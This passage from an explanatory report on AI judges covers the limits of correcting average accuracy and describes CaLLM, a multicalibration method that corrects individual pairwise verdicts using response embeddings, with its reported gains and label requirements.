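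The limit applies only to estimating average accuracy. The best-case judge above rejects all 20 wrong answers and 20 correct ones. It reduces the number of labels needed by only 37.5%, but it would be an excellent filter because all 60 answers it accepts are correct.

### Correcting single verdicts

The Rogan-Gladen correction and PPI++ correct an average but don't change individual verdicts. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes CaLLM, a method for correcting individual verdicts when a judge compares two responses. It uses multicalibration, which requires stated confidence to match the success rate within many groups of cases as well as overall. For example, a judge might be right in 80% of the comparisons where it states 80% confidence, but in only 65% of those where it prefers the longer response. Ordinary recalibration can't fix this because it adjusts every 80% confidence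 score in the same way.

CaLLM takes three inputs: a set of comparisons with human verdicts, the judge's confidence in each, and an embedding of each response (a list of numbers that summarises the text). An algorithm searches the embeddings and confidence values for groups where the judge is consistently over- or underconfident, then adjusts the judge's confidence for those groups. A developer can also name groups to check, such as comparisons where one response comes from the judge's own model family, so the method is relevant to self-preference. However, it hasn't been shown to work for a model choosing among its own answers.

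The main tests used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge on five datasets. CaLLM reduced the median calibration error by about 64% for groups defined by position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, and from 63% to 69% on a set of 73,900 safety comparisons. Naming the groups reduced the calibration errors further.

CaLLM improved accuracy, unlike the recalibration in Landesberg's study, which left the ranking of responses unchanged. CaLLM can reverse a verdict because it uses information about the responses as well as the judge's score. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from the judge. With enough human verdicts, a program could learn to predict preferences from the embeddings alone, and comparing CaLLM with that program would show how much the judge's score adds.

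CaLLM also needs many labels to work well. The tests used four fifths of each dataset for the correction, or about 59,000 comparisons for the safety set. On the smallest dataset, which provided fewer than 600 comparisons for the correction, CaLLM only matched the best alternative's accuracy of 81%, and its calibration errors for position and model family were still about 12% to 13%. Its guarantees are weaker for rare groups and don't cover biases that can't be detected from the embeddings.
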